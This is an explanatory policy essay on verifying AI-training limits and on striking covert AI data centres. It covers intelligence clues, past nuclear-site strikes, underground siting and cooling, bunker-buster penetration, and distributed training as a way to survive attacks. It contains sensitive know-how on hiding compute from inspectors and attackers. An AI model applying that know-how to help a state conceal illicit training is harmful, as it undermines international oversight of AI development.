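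It's hard to judge from public information how much of this intelligence governments already collect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use ways of monitoring AI computing without other countries' cooperation. This suggests it doesn't think the present methods are adequate.

Inspectors could settle many of these questions by going inside, but they would need to know where to go. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide a group of 16 chips. If a project used 130 such groups for two years, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random inspections are much less useful against a project in a single building. With 2,000 possible locations, inspectors would have to visit 1,900 for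 the same 95% chance.

A government might refuse to let inspectors in. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, but an innocent state may also refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues propose several responses well short of force when the evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site more closely, demand greater access, or ask the owner to switch off the chips while they investigate. These steps could resolve the doubt or at least strengthen the case for action, although they would also warn the owner.

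### When two clues are really one

Baker and colleagues argue that a treaty could rely on six largely independent layers of verification. Security features in the chips would record what the chips do. Separate devices would monitor the traffic between chips, and others would measure the chips' power use. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies would be the other three layers. Each layer could expose a violation alone, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

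Invented numbers can illustrate the value of independent clues. Suppose analysts have a list of 2,000 suspicious buildings, of which 100 are covert AI sites. One kind of clue, such as an informant's report, turns up for 80% of the covert sites and 8% of the ordinary buildings. A second kind, such as a purchase record, turns up at the same rates.

| Evidence about a building | Covert sites with this evidence | Ordinary buildings with this evidence | Chance that the building is a covert site |
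|---|---|---|---|
| One clue | 80 | 152 | 34% |
| Two independent clues | 64 | 12 | 84% |
| Two partly related clues | 64 | 76 | 46% |
| Two clues from the same source | 80 | 152 | 34% |

The second clue raises the probability from 34% to 84% because few ordinary buildings produce two unrelated false alarms. But if the informant also supplied the purchase record, a lie would make both clues false, so the probability would stay at 34%. An analyst who didn't know where the record came from would still report 84%.

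Clues can also be partly related, as satellite pictures and power records are. In the table's third case, an ordinary building with one false clue has a 50% chance of having the other, perhaps because two informants heard the same rumour. The probability that a building with both clues is the right target is then only 46%. Even if it really were 84%, about one strike in six would hit the wrong building.

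A state acting without a treaty would have far fewer than six layers. It couldn't put monitors on a rival's chips or interview the rival's staff, so it would depend mostly on its intelligence agencies, with some help from satellites and public records. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on people inside the project being willing to talk or bad at lying, so a government that chose its staff carefully enough could weaken all three at once.

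MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. That is plausible under the treaty MIRI proposes, but much less certain for a rival working from outside.

### Iraq before 1991

Searches for secret weapons sites have failed before. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared, but it was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. When the American-led bombing campaign began in January 1991, planners had two nuclear targets on their list. The US Air Force's survey of the war later reported that inspectors had found more than 20 sites, 16 of them major ones.

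Part of the problem was that Iraq separated uranium with large electromagnets, an unexpected method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector described the equipment, satellites photographed Iraqi crews moving it, and inspectors caught up with trucks carrying it away. Iraq had accepted the inspectors' right of entry only after its military defeat.

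*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes this as one of several failures by an inspection system that focused on declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system, and its strongest version has had no known major failure, although few states are known to have tested it. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

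### Al-Shifa and the war of 2003

In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also cited links between the factory, Osama bin Laden and Iraq's chemical weapons programme.

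The factory made medicines. American officials admitted they had not known who owned it when they attacked, and the government later released the owner's frozen assets. Officials involved in the decision continued to defend it, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Laboratory results can look like hard evidence even when, as here, they depend on a single agent having taken the sample from the right place and on nobody having contaminated it.

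The intelligence on Iraq in 2003 seemed much broader. American agencies had judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They cited defectors, satellite pictures and purchases of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges but were actually for rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

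Many of the clues about Iraq's weapons were not independent. Nearly all the intelligence about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying. A presidential commission also found that satellites had begun photographing suspected chemical sites more often, so analysts may have mistaken extra pictures for extra activity. Analysts watching a suspected AI site could easily make the same mistake, because more frequent pictures would show more lorries, workers and nights with the cooling running.

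Saddam Hussein added to the confusion. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors visited hundreds of sites and found no active programme, but American officials tended to take this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. If analysts treat both finding something and finding nothing as evidence of a weapons programme, further inspections can't change their minds.

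### The Syrian reactor and Fordow

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building near al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American analysts had already seen it in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was, because Syria had disguised the outside. Before the strike, Israel obtained photographs taken inside during construction, which showed a reactor much like the one North Korea uses to produce plutonium at Yongbyon. The photographs fit other American evidence that Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters.

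This intelligence was right. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site, but IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

The United States and Israel drew different conclusions from nearly the same evidence. American agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting the plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore declined to bomb it. Israel considered an undeclared reactor dangerous enough to justify a strike. A government that finds a secret AI data centre could face much the same choice, with excellent evidence that the computers exist but weak evidence about what they are for.

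Intelligence agencies also succeeded with Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a new plant. American officials said they had watched the site for several years, but had waited to reveal it until they were confident of its purpose, because a tunnel could have many uses. Inspectors visited in October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. The United States bombed it in 2025.

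The five famous cases suggest what good evidence looks like. At al-Kibar, analysts had a location, pictures from inside the building and a separate explanation of who had helped to build it, while at al-Shifa they had a location and one disputed sample. Five cases can't show how often intelligence is right, however, especially since nobody can count the sites that remain hidden.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

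A large AI project resembles a nuclear programme in ways that help intelligence agencies. Both need expensive buildings, skilled people and equipment from a small number of suppliers. Both also leave years of purchases and construction to examine, at least when the state starts from nothing. A spy or defector can be equally valuable in either case.

AI training differs most from uranium enrichment in the evidence it leaves behind. Enriching uranium spreads microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. In 2003, inspectors found enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran even though Iran had renovated the building. Training an AI model leaves no such residue. Once the operators have deleted or moved the files, the chips look the same as chips that have only served customers.

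Heat is also less informative about data centres than about nuclear reactors. *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment in which analysts used thermal images to conclude that a supposedly dormant North Korean reactor was probably running. The finding was significant because a reactor of this kind makes plutonium when it runs, but a running data centre could be doing almost any kind of computing.

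The owner of a commercial data centre can stop serving customers and start a training run the same day, whereas a state would need far longer to turn an ordinary factory into an enrichment plant. The evidence that justified a strike could therefore be out of date within hours. A strike could also come years too early, if analysts mistook a commercial data centre for part of a secret project.

Finally, chips can be moved, whereas Syria could not move its reactor once Israel had found it. In standard eight-chip servers, 10,000 H100s weigh roughly 160 tonnes, which a small fleet of lorries could carry away in a night. The owner would need another building with enough power and cooling, and would lose time reconnecting everything. But if an attacker spent several weeks checking its evidence, the chips might be gone before it struck.

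## Whether underground and hardened sites would be safe

A government that feared an air strike could put its chips under a mountain, which might hide them or protect them from bombs, but not necessarily both. Since 2020 Iran has been digging tunnels into Pickaxe Mountain, close to its main uranium enrichment site at Natanz, and commercial satellites can see the work. Even so, the United States didn't bomb the tunnels in June 2025 or in the months of strikes that began in February 2026 (Cook 2026, *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*). The tunnels may be too deep for any bomb that isn't nuclear.

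### Hiding the digging

Digging tunnels produces a lot of broken rock. The entrances at Pickaxe Mountain are 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall, according to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. Suppose a builder dug 500 metres of tunnel that size, leading to a hall of the same height with 2,000 square metres of floor, enough for 10,000 H100s. The builder would have to remove 40,000 cubic metres of rock, which would swell to about 60,000 once broken up and fill some 4,000 large lorries. A heap of it 5 metres high would cover about 120 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image.

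Outsiders can learn a lot from such traces, as Joseph Rodgers and Douglas Comstock show in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study of Pickaxe Mountain from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They relied partly on satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. Undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse and looks dark, while walls and graded roads look bright, so comparing images over six years shows when people were building.

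The images showed heavy construction until April 2024, then a quieter period. In 2026 there was more activity on the roads than at any earlier time, but less freshly exposed soil. Sharper photographs showed new concrete around the entrances and crews removing the spoil heaps. Rodgers and Comstock concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging to fitting out the inside.

The pictures show much less about the inside. Analysts at the James Martin Center estimated from the spoil heaps and other satellite data that the facility was 80 to 100 metres deep. But CSIS points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it runs downwards or straight ahead. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm this nor rule it out, but it doubted that the site was enriching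 uranium yet because construction was continuing.

These analysts also knew where to look, because Iran had announced the project. A state could avoid most of the digging by using a tunnel or mine it already had. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) cites a Pentagon estimate of 10,000 hardened or deeply buried sites in potential adversaries' territory, about a fifth of them with a major strategic role. A new power line to one of these sites would be a clue, but military tunnels also need power for other purposes.

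Tunnels can hide a facility even when its approximate location is known. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but has never let inspectors see it. The agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. But Western intelligence agencies found Fordow, the mountain plant near Qom, before it opened.

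### Getting rid of the heat

A data centre produces as much heat underground as it would on the surface. Rock conducts heat too slowly to carry it away, so the operator has to bring the heat to the surface in water or air.

A 100 MW site gives off 100 million joules of heat every second. It takes about 42,000 joules to warm a litre of water by 10 °C, so removing that heat with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 2,400 litres, or 2.4 cubic metres, a second. That would fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. A 10 MW site would need a tenth as much water.

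Fairly small pipes could carry these large flows. With water moving at 2 metres a second, a 100 MW site would need a pipe about 1.2 metres across, and a 10 MW site one of about 40 centimetres. Air holds so much less heat by volume that a 100 MW site would need about 8,300 cubic metres of it a second for the same 10 °C rise. At 10 metres a second, that much air would need 17 tunnels the size of those at Pickaxe Mountain. A large buried site would therefore almost certainly use water, which would also leave fewer large openings for a bomb to enter.

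The site still has to release the heat from the warm water. Cooling towers would reveal an underground site nearly as easily as one above ground. Discharging the water into a river or the sea would spread the heat out. If a river carries 100 cubic metres a second, 100 MW of heat would warm it by about a quarter of a degree after mixing, and 10 MW by about a fortieth of a degree. Close to the outlet, the water would still be up to 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, which a detailed thermal image might show.

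Heat from a covert facility would be harder to identify near an existing industrial plant. A nuclear power station that produces 1,000 MW of electricity sheds roughly 2,000 MW of heat, so another 100 MW would add only 5%, which an outsider might easily attribute to the weather or a change in output. But the need for water or a nearby plant that already gives off heat reduces the number of places to search. Few mountains have both suitable tunnels and a large river, and investigators could start with those.

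### Centrifuge halls and data centres

Discussions of buried AI sites often use Iran's enrichment plants as a model. The two kinds of facility need similar amounts of space but very different amounts of power. Iran planned to put about 50,000 centrifuges in roughly 50,000 square metres of underground halls at Natanz, or about one per square metre. The table uses that spacing for a plant the size of Fordow and assumes 300 watts per centrifuge, which is probably too high even when the other equipment is included. It also assumes that a data centre's floor area grows in proportion to its number of chips.

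| | 3,000 centrifuges | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | about 3,000 m² | about 2,000 m² | about 20,000 m² |
| Power, and so heat | about 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Cooling water, warmed by 10 °C | about 24 litres a second | 240 litres a second | 2,400 litres a second |

A state that can dig an underground site like Fordow can also dig a hall for 10,000 H100s, but the hall would need about ten times as much power and cooling as Fordow.

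Companies already run data centres underground. The internet provider Bahnhof runs one, Pionen, in a former civil-defence bunker in Stockholm, under about 30 metres of granite and with backup generators of around 1.5 MW. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast and cools its computers with fjord water. It houses Olivia, a Norwegian research supercomputer with about 300 Nvidia AI processors. The operator has advertised a potential capacity of more than 200 MW in 120,000 square metres.

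Lefdal is evidence that 100 MW underground is possible where someone has already dug the caverns and cold water is plentiful. It is weaker evidence about a covert site, because its owners wanted cheap cooling and had no reason to hide the entrance or the power lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a developer could spare the time and effort to build underground. Time seems a bigger obstacle than money. Building a hall for 100,000 H100s and its access tunnel would require digging out about 184,000 cubic metres. Even at $1,000 a cubic metre, that would cost $184 million, or about 5% of what a 100 MW data centre costs. But Iran was still building at Pickaxe Mountain six years after it began. A rich country would probably be faster, and could start digging before it had any chips. A developer in a close race would still lose years if it started digging only after a threat.

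### How rock stops a bomb

A bunker-buster is a heavy steel bomb that drives itself into the ground before it explodes. The National Research Council describes a formula for how far it gets, which engineers derived from test drops. For a heavy bomb it is roughly:

Depth in metres = 0.0000175 × S × N × (m/A)<sup>0.7</sup> × (V − 30.5)

S measures how easily the ground gives way, N depends on the shape of the bomb's nose, m/A is the bomb's mass in kilograms per square metre of cross-section, and V is its speed in metres per second. A long, thin, heavy bomb penetrates deepest, but the ground matters most, because S is about ten times higher for silty clay than for medium-strength rock. The study applied the formula to several designs, including a 2.7-tonne bomb that hits at 500 metres per second.

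| Ground | S | Depth reached by the 2.7-tonne bomb | Rough maximum for any design in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 7.5 m | 12 m |
| Low-strength rock | 1.30 | 12.8 m | 30 m |
| Silty clay | 8.00 | 79 m | 140 m |

A faster bomb goes deeper, but only up to the speed at which it breaks. Stopping within a few metres of rock subjects it to thousands of times the force of gravity, and the explosive and fuse have to survive that. Cracks and layers of different hardness in the rock can also bend the bomb or turn it aside.

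The largest American bunker-buster, the GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 tonnes, and only the B-2 bomber can carry it into combat. CSIS repeats reports that it can penetrate 60 metres but doesn't specify the material. The GBU-57 has only slightly more mass per square metre of cross-section than the study's 2.7-tonne bomb, so the formula predicts that at the same speed it would penetrate about 8 metres of medium-strength rock. If that is even roughly right, the 60-metre figure is for soft ground, and a hall 80 metres deep in granite is much better protected than that figure suggests.

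The explosion damages rock some distance beyond the bomb, but the National Research Council thought conventional weapons were unlikely to work against targets the bomb itself couldn't reach. It concluded that only nuclear weapons could reach many of the most important buried sites. It calculated that a 300-kiloton nuclear bomb exploding a few metres underground could threaten sites down to about 200 metres, and a one-megaton bomb down to about 300 metres. Most of the underground command centres and missile tunnels it describes are less than 250 metres deep, though a few are 500 or even 700 metres deep.

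A nuclear strike on an underground site could kill anywhere from hundreds of people to more than a million, depending on the location, the wind and the size of the bomb. It is very hard to imagine a government using nuclear weapons to enforce a limit on AI training, so the relevant depth in practice is how far down conventional bombs can reach.

### Twelve bombs on Fordow

The best test so far came on 22 June 2025, when American B-2s used the GBU-57 in combat for the first time. They dropped 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz, which Israel had already attacked. Israel controlled the air but had no bomb that could reach Fordow, which is reportedly at least 80 metres underground.

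The bombers aimed at ventilation shafts instead of trying to dig through 80 metres of rock. CSIS describes pairs of bombs, with the second falling into the hole made by the first, and counts six craters. At a briefing a few days later, General Dan Caine, then the most senior American officer, said that at each of two shafts the first bomb knocked off a concrete cap and the next four went down the shaft to explode inside. American analysts had studied the site for more than 15 years, and CSIS thinks the attackers may have had plans of the site.

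Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. But a leaked preliminary assessment from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set it back only months, according to CNN's account, relayed in razomua.media's *US strikes Iran's nuclear facilities*. CNN said the assessment also found that the damage was largely limited to structures on the surface. Ynet's *IAEA chief* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, soon said Fordow's centrifuges were "no longer operational".

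Some of these statements are compatible because they are about different things. Grossi expected heavy damage partly because centrifuges spin so fast that a strong vibration can wreck them. The hall could therefore be standing while every machine in it was useless. A programme with spare centrifuges and uranium elsewhere could also recover within months, however badly Fordow was damaged.

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), so nobody outside Iran has been able to check the damage. This matters because attackers have been too optimistic before. After American teams examined bombed caves in Afghanistan, the head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, James Tegnelia, told a Senate panel that the military had "not progressed as much as we had initially believed", according to Air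 & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth*.

Later events suggest that the damage was serious. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. If the damage had been mostly on the surface, Iran would probably have started repairs within those sixteen months. But Iran may have expected more bombing and decided to work somewhere else.

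Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, argues that Iran spent several months clearing the blocked entrances to its damaged tunnels, then moved the surviving centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS could not confirm this claim. The IAEA also still can't verify what became of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade.

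### Why Pickaxe Mountain would be harder

The tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain lie 100 to 135 metres down in granite, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ben-Yishai cites. They are probably deeper than Fordow, though the estimates for both are uncertain. Nobody has published plans of the inside, and CSIS expects Iran to have learned from the attack on Fordow's shafts. The entrances are U-shaped, which would keep a missile from flying straight in and weaken the shock of an explosion outside.

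The attacker's weapons may improve too. The Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that might go deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). For now it has few of the existing bombs and is still replacing the 14 it used. Any other country attacking a deep site would have to do so without the B-2 bomber, and the United States would face much stronger air defences flying it over China or Russia than it did over Iran.

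Fordow may also make bombs look more effective than they would be against a data centre. Servers should tolerate shaking far better than centrifuges do, especially on shock-absorbing mounts like those militaries have long used in bunkers. AI chips have no moving parts, although the fans and pumps around them do, and a burst coolant pipe could ruin a rack. A bomb that exploded inside the hall would certainly destroy a lot of equipment, but one that only shook the mountain might do very little damage. There seems to be no public test of how a rack of AI chips copes with a nearby underground explosion.

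### Cutting off power and cooling

An attacker who can't reach a buried data hall can attack what it depends on, which military specialists call a functional kill. One specialist quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep* expects nearly every buried facility to have "a collection of Achilles’ heels". At Isfahan in June 2025, for example, the United States fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances rather than the tunnels themselves.

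The power supply is the obvious target at an underground site. A 100 MW site that uses the grid needs a substation and power lines on the surface, and an ordinary missile can destroy them. Israel hit the power supply at Natanz on 13 June 2025, as CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions* describes, and the IAEA said that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges underground. A power cut would do less harm to a data centre, which could resume training from its last checkpoint when the power came back, so the attacker would have to keep the power off.

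The harder underground sites typically have redundant ventilation, power and communications, according to a chapter of the National Research Council's study. Generators inside the mountain would free a data centre from the grid, but they need fuel. If the generators are 40% efficient, a training run like Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s would burn about 35 million litres of diesel in 58 days. Delivering that fuel during the run would take around 17 tanker lorries a day, and an enemy watching the site could see them. A run on 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty with only about 70,000 litres, or two tankers.

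A small nuclear reactor would solve the fuel problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and suggests that a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to AI sites, though not easily. But a reactor would make the heat problem worse, because it would give off about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity. A 100 MW site would have to get rid of about 300 MW of heat, including the heat from the electricity it uses.

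Losing cooling is harder to withstand than losing grid power, because an owner can store enough fuel for weeks but a reserve of cold water runs out quickly. An Olympic pool's worth of water, warming by 20 °C, would absorb the heat from a 100 MW site for about 35 minutes, or from a 10 MW site for about six hours. The chips would then have to slow down or stop. Cooling towers on the surface are easy to see and hit, but pipes that run underground to a river or the sea are much harder to find, and the owner could lay several with their intakes far apart.

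Blocking the entrances or cutting the communications would be less effective. Unlike a uranium plant, which has to send its product out through a door, a data centre produces a file. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would fit on a single drive. A site that holds all its own chips and data can train without any outside connection, and with spare parts, food and air, the staff could keep working behind a collapsed entrance while others dug it out.

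How long a strike shuts a site down depends largely on how quickly the owner can repair it. Repairing a substation might take days or weeks if the owner keeps spare transformers in the tunnel, and many months if it has to order new ones. The attacker can hit the substation again with ordinary missiles, which are far more plentiful than GBU-57s, but it has to keep watching the site and remain willing to strike. A 100 MW site has so much equipment outside, or needs such large fuel deliveries, that a persistent attacker could probably keep it shut most of the time. A 10 MW site might fit everything except a water pipe and an exhaust vent inside the mountain.

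## Whether spreading training over many sites defeats targeting

A government that can't fit all its chips under a mountain could divide them among many ordinary buildings. An attacker would then have to find most of the sites, and each would be smaller and harder to recognise. This only helps if the sites can still train one model together, which used to be impractical because the connections between distant buildings were too slow.

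### Why the chips normally share a building

In ordinary training, the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step, several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Over a slow connection, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

For a model with 100 billion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, a full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes. Suppose the run has 250,000 steps of 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole run needs 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly more than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow. The table shows how long one site would spend just sending its corrections.

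| How often the sites exchange corrections | Data sent by each site | Household connection (100 megabits a second) | Business line (10 gigabits a second) | One data-centre link (400 gigabits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50 million GB | 127 years | 15 months | 12 days |
| Every 500 steps | 100,000 GB | 93 days | 22 hours | 33 minutes |

A data centre uses thousands of its fast links at once, so it can exchange data at every training step. Sites with only household connections could not, but exchanging data every 500 steps would cut the sending time to about three months, even without compression.

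### How sites can train apart

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and other researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with a copy of the same model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for up to a few hundred steps. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the new version.

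DiLoCo's inventors could leave as many as 500 steps between merges with only a small loss in quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Some loss is hard to avoid because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill.

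Training becomes less efficient as it is spread over more sites. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model.

Later versions of DiLoCo also handle hardware failures, which makes them relevant to an attacker. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each group of chips train at its own pace while a central program merges whatever changes have arrived. They simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, where some chip fails more than once a minute. With the chips in eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that drops faulty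 chips and carries on, and the finished models were about equally good.

Those failures were temporary and the models were small, so this did not test the permanent loss of whole sites. Still, the design suggests that destroying one of eight equal sites would remove about an eighth of the computing power without stopping the run. Losing the central program would interrupt the merging, but that program runs on ordinary processors, which are much easier to replace than AI chips.

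### What distributed runs have achieved

The largest runs over the internet are still small by the standards of leading AI companies.

| Training run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Sites at one time | Time lost to exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | up to 14 | 18% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | not reported | not reported |
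| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | up to 20 | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 (2025), conventional | not published | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – | – |
| Marin (2026), conventional | 535 billion, of which 23 billion are active at a time | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> (planned) | – | – |

The participants in Covenant-72B each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged their changes to the model in about 70 seconds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). INTELLECT-1 had needed more than eight minutes for each exchange, although its model was a seventh of the size. Much of the improvement came from compression, which shrank the data exchanged in Covenant-72B by a factor of more than 146.

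Short exchanges don't guarantee a good model. On MMLU, a test with four possible answers to each question, Consilience scored 24%, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly ahead of the 66% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 was slightly better on some other tests. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that distributed training at this scale need not ruin a model. However, Llama 2 came out in 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B.

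Grok 4's training took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's, and the gap to the largest runs of 2026 is probably wider. Even Marin, an open research project far from the frontier, planned to use more than five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for the main stage of training. The run uses 11 Nvidia racks, or 792 chips, for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

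Most of this gap seems to come from a lack of chips. Covenant-72B typically ran on fewer than 200, and its training method left them idle only a small part of the time. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the leading models, but doubts that the groups now attempting it will gather enough computing power this decade. A government with hundreds of thousands of chips wouldn't have that shortage.

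Google DeepMind (2026) also tested the method on its own network, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It said existing connections between data centres can provide that speed.

Reinforcement learning, another stage of training, is even easier to spread out. A model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so distant sites can do it separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that Epoch AI describes, the machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights.

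### A company with several huge campuses

Different groups have different reasons to spread training out. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse companies that link large clusters with communities that pool their computers over the internet. A government with dozens of medium-sized secret sites is a third case, and the hardest for an attacker.

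Companies link their campuses mainly to get enough electricity. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join them across regions. Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

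Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger example, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would exchange corrections at every step, as in ordinary training, through 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. Each step would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

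Spreading training over 23 sites would not hide the project, because every site would draw at least 300 MW, about as much as Colossus 1, and the builders would need permits for the cables. An attacker would have 23 large targets instead of one enormous target, but might not have to hit them all. If the sites exchange corrections at every step, all of them must finish a step before any can start the next. Destroying one site, or cutting the fibre in the right place, would then hold up the rest until engineers reorganised the run.

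After an attack, the owner could switch to a method like DiLoCo and continue training at the remaining sites. Training would be somewhat less efficient, but an attacker can't count on cutting a few cables to stop a company that has prepared for it.

### A state with dozens of medium sites

A hidden project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips could split them across 50 sites of 10 MW, each close to the size at which satellite searches start to be unreliable. At a single site, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days. Extrapolating from the efficiency loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites suggests that training across 50 would need about 2.1 times as much compute and take about 25 days. The true loss could be smaller, since Rahman's review of the experiments found that larger models suffer less from drift, but nobody has published a training run that links so many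 large sites.

The sites might not need new cables. A full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second business line. If the 25-day run had 250,000 steps and the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, an exchange would be due every 72 minutes, so each could finish in the background before the next began.

If an attacker then found and destroyed 40 of the 50 sites, the remaining 10 would have 100,000 H100e and could finish a run of the same size in about three months, provided they still had power and could communicate with one another. Losing four fifths of the chips would add a couple of months to a run that started from the beginning. This calculation is simplified, and a government under bombardment would have many other problems, but it suggests that an attacker has to find nearly all the sites to prevent the training.

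Uncertain intelligence also becomes a bigger problem with more targets. If analysts were 84% sure of each of 50 buildings, they should expect about eight not to be training sites. A president who might accept a small chance of bombing one wrong building would have to accept bombing several.

Dividing the chips among many sites doesn't reduce the total power they need, so investigators with access to a country's electricity records might notice a group of new, steady 10 MW loads even if no single one looked suspicious.

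### Volunteers with thousands of small machines

A network of volunteers has almost no targets worth bombing, because its computers may be spread across homes, offices and rented server rooms in dozens of countries, with perhaps only a few chips at each site. At least 70 participants joined the Covenant-72B training run at some point, and others could replace anyone who left.

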